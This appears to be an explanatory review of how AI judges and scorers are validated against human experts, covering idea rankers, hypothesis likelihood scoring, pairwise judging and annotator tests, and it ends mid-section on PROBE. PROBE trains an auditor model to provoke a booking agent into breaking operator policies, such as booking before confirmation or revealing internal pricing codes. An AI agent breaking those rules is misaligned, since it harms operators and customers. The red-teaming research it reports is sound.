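
### One pool of ideas, ranked by a model and by a person

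An older study had two scorers judge the same candidates, which makes the scorer's effect easier to isolate. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 NLP researchers to write one idea each and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. The model wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

A ranker based on the same model expanded the ideas and compared them in pairs over five rounds, and its top 49 formed one selection. The study's first author picked another 49 from the same pool by hand. The two selections shared 17 ideas, more than the roughly two expected by chance, but differed on the other 32.

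Expert reviewers then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. The model's picks averaged 4.83 overall and the researcher's 5.32. Both averages include the 17 shared ideas, so the difference comes entirely from the other 32 in each selection, where the researcher's picks averaged about 0.75 points higher. Both selections came from one pool, so the model's selection gap was at least 0.49 points on the reviewers' scale. Human-written ideas averaged 4.69, so replacing human writers with the model and its ranker raised the overall score by 0.14 points, less than the 0.49 gained by replacing the model ranker with a person.

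Si and colleagues validated the ranker on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given an accepted and a rejected paper rewritten as proposals, it identified the accepted one 71.4% of the time. On the study's own ideas, it was only 53.3% accurate at separating the top quarter from the bottom quarter by reviewers' scores. When they split the study's reviewers into two groups and tested one against the other, accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 71.9% for the ICLR reviewers.

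Part of the ranker's decline therefore reflects noisier human scores. The gap between 53.3% and 56.1% is also small for a sample of about 60 ideas, the top and bottom quarters combined, so these percentages alone can't show that the reviewers were better than the ranker. The difference between the two selections is stronger evidence that the ranker missed good ideas.

### Testing the human scores by carrying out the ideas

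Agreement among experts shows that their scores are reproducible, but they could all be wrong about which ideas will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who did not know whether a person or a model had proposed each idea, scored the papers and their code.

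| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, and lower on all four afterwards. With only 19 human and 24 model ideas, the final differences between the groups could be due to chance. But scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure.

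Scores before and after were almost unrelated. The Spearman correlation for the overall score was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.12 for the human ones. The 95% interval for the model's ideas runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so a moderate positive relation is still possible. The original reviews were also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Even so, the first set of scores would have been little help in choosing which projects to fund.

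Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out what had changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards they looked at the results and also noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and heavy computing requirements. The researchers who carried out the ideas had changed some experimental details, and in six of the model's ideas they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Excluding those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

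Selection may also have contributed to the drop. The model's ideas were chosen from about 200 per topic because they looked the most promising, while each human writer submitted one idea. Choosing this way from a large pool favours ideas that seem better when read than when carried out.

The final scores are also an imperfect measure of the ideas, because they depended partly on the skill of whoever carried out each project. But reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so poor execution is unlikely to explain the scores of the model's ideas.

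Given this result, a high human ceiling does not show that experts prefer the research that will succeed. Discussion and filtering made TASTE's labels more reproducible, but Baig and colleagues did not carry out the proposals, so a model could match the researchers' preferences and still be poor at finding research that succeeds.

### Later outcomes as an answer key

Carrying out each idea takes about a hundred hours, so some benchmarks use completed research instead. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Those reviewers had read the full papers, so their scores could reflect the experiments as well as the idea.

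Other benchmarks use later outcomes instead of expert scores. In *Proof of Time*, models receive evidence from before a cutoff date and forecast later citations, awards and changes in researchers' agendas. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the slope of a line fitted to the number of citations over time. It uses this measure as a sign of how far a paper has helped other research along, and notes that the measure favours improvements to algorithms and efficiency that many others can reuse. A sound study in a small field may score poorly, and a proposal that nobody pursued has no citations.

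## Scientific hypotheses: one candidate pool, several scoring methods

A proposal that nobody has carried out has no known result to check a score against, but a published paper at least shows which hypothesis its researchers pursued. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) uses published papers to compare scoring methods. For each of 1,323 papers, a scorer received a summary of earlier work, a research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of them the published one. Every method scored the same candidates, so differences in the results can't come from the pool. Random guessing would rank the published hypothesis first for 6.25% of papers.

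Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had built the pools for *ResearchBench*, a benchmark covering 12 disciplines. A language model extracted the published hypothesis from each paper and the earlier works that had inspired it, usually two or three. To make the 15 distractors, a model wrote ten hypotheses from only some of those works and five from papers that had not inspired the research. Five doctoral students checked the extraction for 62 papers and found no major error in 91.9% of them.

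### Scoring a hypothesis by its probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, written z, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / (sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

Rajwal and colleagues gave a model the background, the question and one hypothesis, then read off the probability of each token in the hypothesis. Their first score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over those tokens:

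NLL = average of −ln p(token)

The hypothesis with the lowest NLL ranks first. If the four tokens of a short hypothesis have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, its NLL is 1.38. Replacing the last token with a rarer synonym that has a probability of 0.01 raises the NLL to 1.96, although the meaning is the same.

The second score is the average of −z, which skips the division by the sum. Adding 5 to every logit at a position changes this score but none of the probabilities. Standard training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix a zero point for the logits.

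Neither method asks the model for a verdict. For comparison, Rajwal and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, prompting it to read all 16 hypotheses at once and list the five most plausible in order. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the published hypothesis first.

| Model | NLL | Raw logits | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% | – |
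| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% | – |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 32.7% | 24.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 16.6% |

The 95% intervals extend two to three points either way, so every result is above chance. Rajwal and colleagues warn that the 53.1% is the highest of 14 combinations and that they singled it out after seeing the results. Choosing the highest probably inflated the figure by only two or three points. The larger uncertainty is whether raw logits would work for another model, since they worked well for three of the seven models and badly for Gemma 2.

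The two probability scores give the cleanest comparison of methods because they use the same model and text and differ only in the formula. Switching from NLL to raw logits raised Llama 3.2 1B's result by 21 points and lowered Gemma 2 2B's by 22, while the average across the seven models barely changed. Rajwal and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's result fell because its design limits the size of its final logits, but they did not test this.

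The gap between GPT-5 and the smaller models is harder to interpret. GPT-5's interface does not expose its logits, and nobody prompted the smaller models as judges, so the comparison changes both the model and the scoring method.

### Prompted judging in a different format

Rajwal and colleagues also counted how often each scorer placed the published hypothesis above a given distractor. Guessing would give 50%. NLL gave 69–74%, and GPT-5 appeared to do worse than guessing, at 37.4%.

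That low figure comes from the treatment of ties. GPT-5 ranked only five of the 16 hypotheses. For 58.3% of papers, the published hypothesis was among the 11 left unranked, and it was scored as losing to all 15 distractors, including the ten that were also unranked. Counting each of those ten ties as half a win raises GPT-5's result to about 57%.

Liu and colleagues had already tested prompted judges on the benchmark in another format. Each judge compared the published hypothesis with one distractor at a time, in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 81.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 81.0%, higher than any of the NLL results and about the same as the best raw-logit result, 82.2%. The evidence therefore shows that several small models scored by probability beat GPT-5 with one particular prompt, but not that probability scoring beats prompted judging in general.

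Other prompted judges did badly. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 91.7% of pairs when the hypotheses swapped places. Seven of the 11 judges scored below 50%. A preference for one position can't explain this, because a judge that always chose the first hypothesis would score exactly 50%. These judges must have tended to prefer the distractors.

### What the probabilities may reflect

A model might assign a hypothesis a high probability because it saw the paper during training, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the result. All the papers date from 2024 or later, although some may have circulated earlier as preprints. Rajwal and colleagues note that the two Llama models, whose training data ends in December 2023, gave the strongest results. The NLL column provides more direct evidence, since the three models whose data ends before 2024 average 34% and the four with later data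 average 33%. Liu and colleagues also repeated their own tests on papers published after July 2024 and found similar results.

A more serious problem, which Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the published hypotheses may be more fluent than the distractors. They attribute any such difference to expert authorship, but in *ResearchBench* a language model extracted the published hypotheses from finished papers and, with different prompts, composed the distractors. The scores could therefore partly reflect which prompt produced the text.

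Under NLL, all seven models ranked the published hypothesis first for 167 papers. If their successes were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The models therefore share some signal, which could be scientific plausibility, style or both. Rajwal and colleagues did not run either of two tests that could separate these. The first is to score each hypothesis again without the background and question, then subtract that score from the original, because a hypothesis that is merely fluent would score well both times. The second is to rewrite all 16 candidates in one style before scoring them.

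Rajwal and colleagues control for length mainly by averaging the score over tokens. This stops long hypotheses from automatically scoring worse, but length still affects the score because later tokens are often easier to predict. They mention a summed score as a further check, but their results use only the average.

The distractors also make the accuracies harder to interpret. A real generator might produce 16 strong variants of one idea, which would be harder to rank than hypotheses built from missing or wrong ingredients. Some distractors may be good hypotheses that nobody has tested, so a judge that ranks one highly isn't necessarily wrong. Rajwal and colleagues plan to have experts rank unpublished hypotheses, which would address both problems.

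### Single scores, pairs and lists

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three formats for prompted judges. A pointwise judge scores each candidate alone, a pairwise judge chooses between two, and a listwise judge sees the whole set. TASTE used pointwise and pairwise judging, while GPT-5's ranking of the 16 hypotheses was listwise.

Single scores often tie. If an evaluator breaks ties at random between two candidates, the accuracy of the choice is

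accuracy = (1 − tie rate) × accuracy on untied pairs + tie rate / 2

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a single judge, GPT-5, on 7,000 pairs of chat responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, because it used only about 20 different values. When it compared the two responses directly, 3.9% tied. Direct comparison raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1% on untied pairs, and from 60.5% to 80.6% when ties were included.

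Landesberg also calculated that the judge achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice with single scores and 61.2% with direct comparison. Direct comparison did not do better in every test with four candidates, and Landesberg took the reference scores for the responses as given.

A judge's overall correlation with reference scores can hide this weakness. In a larger test with four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's single scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

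*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for long responses. Judges had to identify the best of four responses in four of the five task types, and the correct one of two in the fifth, mathematical reasoning. Each judge either chose from the set or scored every response separately. If the best response tied with any other, the whole item counted as an error.

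| Model | Choosing from the set | Scoring singly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

This table omits a sixth model, Claude Opus 4, because its published average for single scoring, 58.9%, is lower than all five results it should summarise.

The rule on ties explains part of the decline. On tasks that supply retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's single scores identified the best of four responses 6.8% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Breaking its ties at random would have raised the result. Huang and colleagues do not report how many errors were ties, so it isn't clear how much worse the judgements themselves were.

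How Huang and colleagues made their answer key also shows how much the instructions matter. Except for mathematics, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the responses against them. Every preferred response had a higher total than the three rejected ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed the preference. Yet in the single-scoring test, GPT-4o put the preferred response strictly first in only 14.2% of question-answering items. GPT-4o's earlier scores had an unfair advantage because they helped to select the items, but the gap is still very large for one model scoring the same responses.

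How ties are counted also affects measured agreement between judges. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compares systems for emotional support, pairs of judge models agreed on 66–76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82–91% when comparisons that either judge called a tie were excluded.

### HypoEval: pairwise ratings checked with experts

Fewer ties don't guarantee a better ranking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases in which a judge's pairwise verdicts look decisive although its single scores barely differ. Evaluators therefore need to check pairwise rankings against something other than the judge.

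Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, ran such a check on HypoEval, a method of scoring hypotheses without relying on a single correct answer. They took 988 cases from six fields, from biomedicine to accident investigation, and removed the conclusions from the source documents. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses. A judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the submissions in pairs, in both orders, and separately scored each one from 1 to 5 on a rubric.

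To turn the pairwise verdicts into ratings, Zhong and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which allows for ties. If two competitors have strengths a and b, and θ sets how common ties are, then

P(first wins) = a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

P(tie) = θ√(ab) / (a + b + θ√(ab))

The models' ratings ran from about 1,290 to 1,654, while their average rubric scores all fell between 4.08 and 4.73. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the ratings spread 430 to 725 times as widely as the rubric scores, depending on the field, but this ratio means little because the two scales have different and arbitrary units. Average rubric scores that are close together can still distinguish models if they are precise. If a model's rubric scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 across the 988 cases, the standard error of its average would be only 0.016.

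The change in order is more informative. Zhong and colleagues also tested the models with a set of structured analysis techniques, which gave 30 entries, and added hypotheses reconstructed from the original documents as a 31st. The pairwise comparison and the rubric ranked 28 of the 31 entries differently. The reconstructed hypotheses ranked eighth in the pairwise comparison and first on the rubric.

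For the human check, experts in three of the six fields made 1,500 pairwise comparisons, and Seed 2.0 Pro judged the same pairs. Zhong and colleagues compared the experts' and the judge's rankings of 16 models using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.97 for finance, 0.85 for social science and 0.53 for biomedicine, where the experts ranked Qwen 3.6 Plus sixth and the judge ranked it fifteenth. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so readers cannot tell how much agreement to expect from the judge.

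The judge's rankings on the expert sample also differed from its rankings on the full benchmark. In both biomedicine and finance, the experts and the judge ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro last on the sample, but the judge ranked it seventh on all the cases in those fields. Agreement on the sample is evidence that the judge shares the experts' preferences, but it doesn't confirm the full ranking.

A second judge, MiMo V2 Pro, agreed with Seed 2.0 Pro in only 66.3% of individual comparisons. Their ratings still had a Spearman correlation of 0.92, so HypoEval is better suited to ranking models than to choosing between two hypotheses.

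The experts compared submissions in pairs, as the judge did, and nobody checked the rubric scores against their choices. Their agreement with the judge supports using Seed 2.0 Pro as a pairwise judge with that prompt, but it does not support the same model's rubric scores. Validation applies to a model together with its prompt, scale and comparison format, so changing any of these calls for a new check.

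## Judge's Verdict: testing 54 automated scorers against human annotators

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges. Unlike Zhong and colleagues' paper, it reported how closely its human annotators agreed with one another, and it based its pass mark on that agreement.

The judge models scored 1,994 answers to questions from six benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, technical support and company documents, among other subjects. Four language models had written the answers, either from memory or with documents to consult. Three expert annotators compared every answer with a reference answer and gave it 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the reference. Each judge did the same task with two prompts, and its final score was the average of the two. The annotators and the judges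 all had the reference answer, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the judges would score without one.

### Correlation first, then agreement

Judge's Verdict first calculated the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the annotators' average. Pearson correlation is similar to Spearman correlation but uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. A judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 to continue.

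For the second step, Han and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between the judge and each annotator, took the average, and compared it with the kappas between the annotators:

z = (judge's average kappa − annotators' average kappa) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Both categories pass.

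The second step is needed because a judge can correlate perfectly with people and still be wrong on every item. Suppose people score four answers 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and a judge scores them 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Every score from the judge is half a point too high, but the correlation is still 1 because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The judge and the people never give the same score, but would agree on 25% of answers by chance, so kappa is (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = −0.33. This judge would still select one of the two best answers, but its average score would be 0.75 instead of 0.25.

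### Which judges passed

Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first step and 27 passed both steps. Twenty-three of those 27 were human-like and four were super-consistent. The table shows eight of the 54 judges.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.61 | Human-like |
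| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.846 | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed second step |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Failed second step |

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. The example with four answers shows that this is true in principle, but here a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges, because the 27 that passed both steps had the 27 highest correlations. Few of these judges can have been much harsher or more generous than their correlations suggested. A judge would have more room to be too harsh or too generous if it had no reference answer or used a ten-point scale.

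The z-scores are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score even though its kappa of 0.798 is below the annotators' average of 0.801. The published z-scores cross zero at a kappa of about 0.78. Han and colleagues say that the human baseline changes with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only the kappas between pairs of humans, which the judge can't affect. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B also have very different z-scores despite having almost the same kappa.

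This matters most for the super-consistent category. The published z-scores imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. With 0.801 as the annotators' average, even Mixtral 8x22B would be only about half a standard deviation above it, and no judge would count as super-consistent.

"Super-consistent" means that a judge agrees with the annotators more than they agree with one another. This differs from the consistency Gupta and colleagues measured for Bloom, which is whether a judge gives the same score each time it reads an answer. Han and colleagues suggest that a super-consistent judge may avoid the slips that individual annotators make, or may follow the majority view and miss good reasons for disagreeing. They say their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

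The label "human-like" also describes only how much a judge agrees with human annotators. Two judges can both reach a kappa of 0.78 while making entirely different mistakes, and neither judge's mistakes have to resemble a person's.

Mixtral 8x22B, which had the highest kappa, was also one of the four models that wrote the answers. Han and colleagues report only one pooled result per judge, so it isn't clear whether Mixtral scored its own answers more generously. They also did not rank the four models as generators.

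### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from a practical decision: whether to use a model instead of recruiting another annotator. Their test needs at least three people who label the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, measure how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the left-out annotator's label. With categories, the measure is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same one. With numerical ratings, it is the distance from their ratings.
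3. Calculate the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator matches at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract a cost margin from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced human share.
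6. Repeat for every annotator, correct for having run several tests, and count the annotators the model beats. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The significance test gives each item a value d, which is 1 if the annotator matches better, −1 if the model does, and 0 for a tie. For n items,

t = (average of d − margin) / (standard deviation of d / √n)

and a sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the model.

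*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applied the test to judges of neuron descriptions. The paper's method describes in words what makes an individual neuron in a language model respond. In one task, the judge sees a text that activated a neuron and picks the best explanation from five descriptions. In the other, it chooses between descriptions from two competing methods. With three annotators, 50 items and a margin of 0.15, the judge beat two of the three annotators on one task and all three on the other, giving winning rates of 0.67 and 1. It passed both times.

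Suppose the model and one annotator match the other two people equally well on 40 of the 50 items, the model matches better on six, and the annotator matches better on four. Then d has an average of (4 − 6)/50 = −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so t is −2.99, the p-value is about 0.002, and the model "beats" the annotator. Without the margin, t would be −0.63 and the p-value about 0.27, which is far from significant.

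If the six and the four were reversed, the p-value would be about 0.045, and the model would lose after the correction for three tests. But with 500 items in the same proportions, the model would win easily, even though the annotator would more often be the better match to the others. A win therefore means the model is not worse by more than the margin, so readers need to know the margin to interpret a win.

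Checking the judge also makes the neuron results easier to interpret. In the task with five descriptions, the judge picked the intended one 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Without a human check, the misses could as easily have come from the judge failing to recognise good descriptions as from the descriptions being poor.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But a model can pass on a whole dataset and still do poorly on some kinds of question. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. An evaluator who needs scores for both kinds of question should test the model on each.

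Calderon and colleagues also found a case where the model with the higher correlation agreed less with the annotators. On ratings of summaries, GPT-4o correlated with the annotators at 0.54 and Mistral 7B at only 0.12. Yet Mistral matched the remaining annotators at least as well as the left-out one did on 62% of items on average, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. They attribute this partly to an imbalance in the ratings. If most summaries deserve a 5, a model that nearly always answers 5 will often match people without telling good summaries from bad ones.

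### Testing without a shared group of annotators

Many projects divide the labelling so widely that no group of people labels the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this situation. It draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and compares agreement with and without the replacement. It repeats this several hundred times. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

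The margin now depends on how much the people disagree. For panels of three, it is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the people)

The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, agreement stays above a set limit after the model's label replaces one human label. The limit is 0.56 when agreement among the human annotators is 0.60, and 0.89 when it is 0.90.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets that covered text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Results varied widely by task, and models sometimes failed on tasks that people found clear. All the judges passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.61.

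One image dataset had independent correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Choosing the items that people label

These tests depend on the quality of the human-labelled sample. Annotators should label items without seeing the judge's verdict, because it may sway them. The items should also be ones that were not used to choose the judge's prompt. When Omar and colleagues let each judge use whichever prompting technique worked best, the number of passing combinations rose from 71 to 95. Some of that gain may be luck, because they used the same items to choose the technique and to test it.

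Testing a judge on rare cases requires a different kind of sample, because a random one may contain too few of them. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judges read each video's transcript, title and description and decided whether they supported the claim. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged between 3.8% and 6.0% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject. A random sample of 100 claims would have contained only about five of these.

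Two annotators therefore labelled 102 and 101 claims, with about half of each sample taken from the claims that Gemini had flagged. The published agreement figures imply the following results for the second annotator:

| Annotator's label | Gemini flagged the claim | Gemini did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 46 | 0 |
| Supported | 5 | 50 |

In this sample, Gemini's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 50/55, or 91%. But flagged claims make up half the sample and only about 5% of the full set, so the sample greatly overrepresents false alarms. We can correct for this by weighting flagged and unflagged claims by their shares of the full set. If the sampled claims are typical of each group, false alarms make up 0.05 × 5/51, or 0.5% of all claims. Correctly unflagged claims make up 95%, so specificity rises to 95/95.5, or about 99.5%. The estimated share of unsupported claims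 is 0.05 × 46/51, or 4.5%, compared with 46% in the sample.

Reweighting also shows that the evidence on missed claims is weak. Each of the 50 unflagged claims represents 1.9% of the full set. If the annotator had found one of them unsupported, Gemini's sensitivity would have been 46/47, or 98%, in the raw sample, but 4.5/(4.5 + 1.9), or about 70%, after reweighting. Even with no errors in 50 claims, the true error rate among unflagged claims could plausibly be as high as 6%, which would put sensitivity at about 45%.

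The remedy is to label more unflagged claims, starting with those most likely to contain errors. GPT-5.2, another of the judges, flagged 12.2–18.7% of claims, so the claims that it flagged and Gemini did not are good candidates. They would form a third group with its own weight. An evaluator could then use the reweighted sensitivity and specificity to correct the measured rate.

Annotators also need enough evidence to catch the judge's mistakes. In a further test, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for a sample of claims, half previously marked as supported and half as unsupported. It now marked 62.6% as supported, because some of the evidence had appeared only on screen. If an annotator and a judge had both read only the transcripts, they would have made the same mistakes and agreed with each other.

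### Agreement on an unclear rubric

A judge can also match the human ceiling because people have as much trouble applying a confusing rubric as the judge does. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models respond when a user disputes their answer. Llama 3.3 70B judged 32,340 responses. One of its tasks was to classify whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. An expert labelled 320 of the responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

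| What the label records | Kappa, judge and first expert | Kappa, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Claim kept or dropped | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Explicit apology | 0.94 | 0.91 |

On the four-way label, the judge agrees with the experts almost as well as they agree with each other, which is the usual benchmark, but the experts' own agreement is low. Much of their disagreement was about how far a model had revised its claim. If a model repeats its claim and adds a caveat, for example, one reader may say that it maintained the claim and another that it modified it. Merging the four categories into "kept" and "dropped" raised both kappas to 0.67. Both exceeded 0.9 on apologies, which are easy to recognise.

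The judge labelled 65.0% of responses as maintaining the model's claim and 18.4% as modifying it. The combined figure of 83.4% is more trustworthy than the split between the two.

The two kappas for the four-way label also come from different samples, 320 responses for the judge and 100 for the second expert. On the 100 responses that both experts labelled, the judge agreed with the first expert less often than the second expert did, although the kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 suggest that they were about equal. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100, and the judge gave the same label on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). Even if it matched the first expert on all the other 31 responses, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100.

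With the categories merged, the judge matched 85.2% of the labels on which the experts agreed. This supports Alnasser and colleagues' view that the definitions were the main difficulty. Clearer definitions, or discussion of the disputed cases as in TASTE, might raise the highest agreement the judge could reach, but the judge would then need a new test.

### When more than one label is reasonable

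Some disagreement would remain under any rubric, because people differ about what is offensive, persuasive or helpful. The standard tests favour the majority in such cases. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always predicts the majority's label gets the best possible score on their measure. If a third of annotators consistently label an item differently, the model still gets that score despite never predicting their label.

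Omar and colleagues simulated this situation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own correct label for every item. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group supplied most of the labels. The researchers propose two variants of the test for evaluators who care about the range of views.

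The first runs the test separately within each group, such as people of one nationality, and can require the model to pass in all of them. This would suit the judge that Ayad and colleagues tested across 12 countries, because majorities in different countries sometimes gave opposite answers. It needs at least three labels per item from every group, so labelling costs rise quickly with the number of groups.

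The second variant needs no group labels. It fails a model that changes the panel's agreement by more than the margin in either direction, because a model that raises agreement may be hiding real differences of opinion. Under the ordinary test, 49 of the 71 passing combinations raised agreement, which is good when each item has one correct label but may be a warning sign when it doesn't. This variant checks only the amount of disagreement, so a model that made random errors at about the right rate could pass without representing anybody's view.

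The test is also less reliable when human agreement is very low, because the margin grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech fall below that level, including one for videos with agreement of 0.04. Passing on such a dataset means that replacing a person with the model changes little, which would also be true if the people's labels were mostly noise.

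## A scorer that failed its human check: auditing agents for policy violations

An automated judge can disagree with people even on a task where people agree with each other. In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), two annotators labelled 208 possible policy violations and disagreed on only one. An automated judge matched their label on only 39.6% of the other 207. The judge had also contributed to the reward for training the generator, so its mistakes could affect the candidates as well as their scores.

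### How PROBE looks for violations

PROBE trains a language model to find situations in which a tool-using agent breaks its operator's rules. In the main experiments, the agent books flights in a simulated system with eight tools and 20 policies. For example, it must quote prices only in US dollars and get the customer's confirmation before booking. An agent can politely make the right booking and still break a policy by booking before the customer has agreed to the price.

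PROBE trains a model, called the auditor, to play the customer. The auditor and the agent, which is the target model, generate the transcripts together. The auditor sees only the conversation, while the scorer also reads the agent's tool calls and the database. The auditor is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the agent is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that stays fixed during training.

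At each training step, the auditor writes four possible next messages. PROBE continues the conversation from each one and rewards the auditor for any violations that follow. The most serious violations earn 4 points and the least serious earn 0.5. Within a conversation, the second violation of the same policy earns half as much as the first, and later ones earn nothing. The auditor also earns smaller rewards for progress towards a booking, for policies it has rarely triggered and for messages that a real customer might write.

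For 16 policies, the scorer is a program that checks a fixed rule, such as whether the agent booked a flight to a restricted destination. For the other four, the training reward also used a language-model judge. These four policies require the agent to mention premium options, suggest a return flight, get confirmation before changing a booking, and keep internal pricing codes private.

### The check against human labels

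Mishra and colleagues had previously tested only whether the judge repeated its verdicts, which it did more than 90% of the time. For the human check, two of the paper's authors independently labelled items from 85 conversations. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the 207 labels they agreed on.

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
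| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

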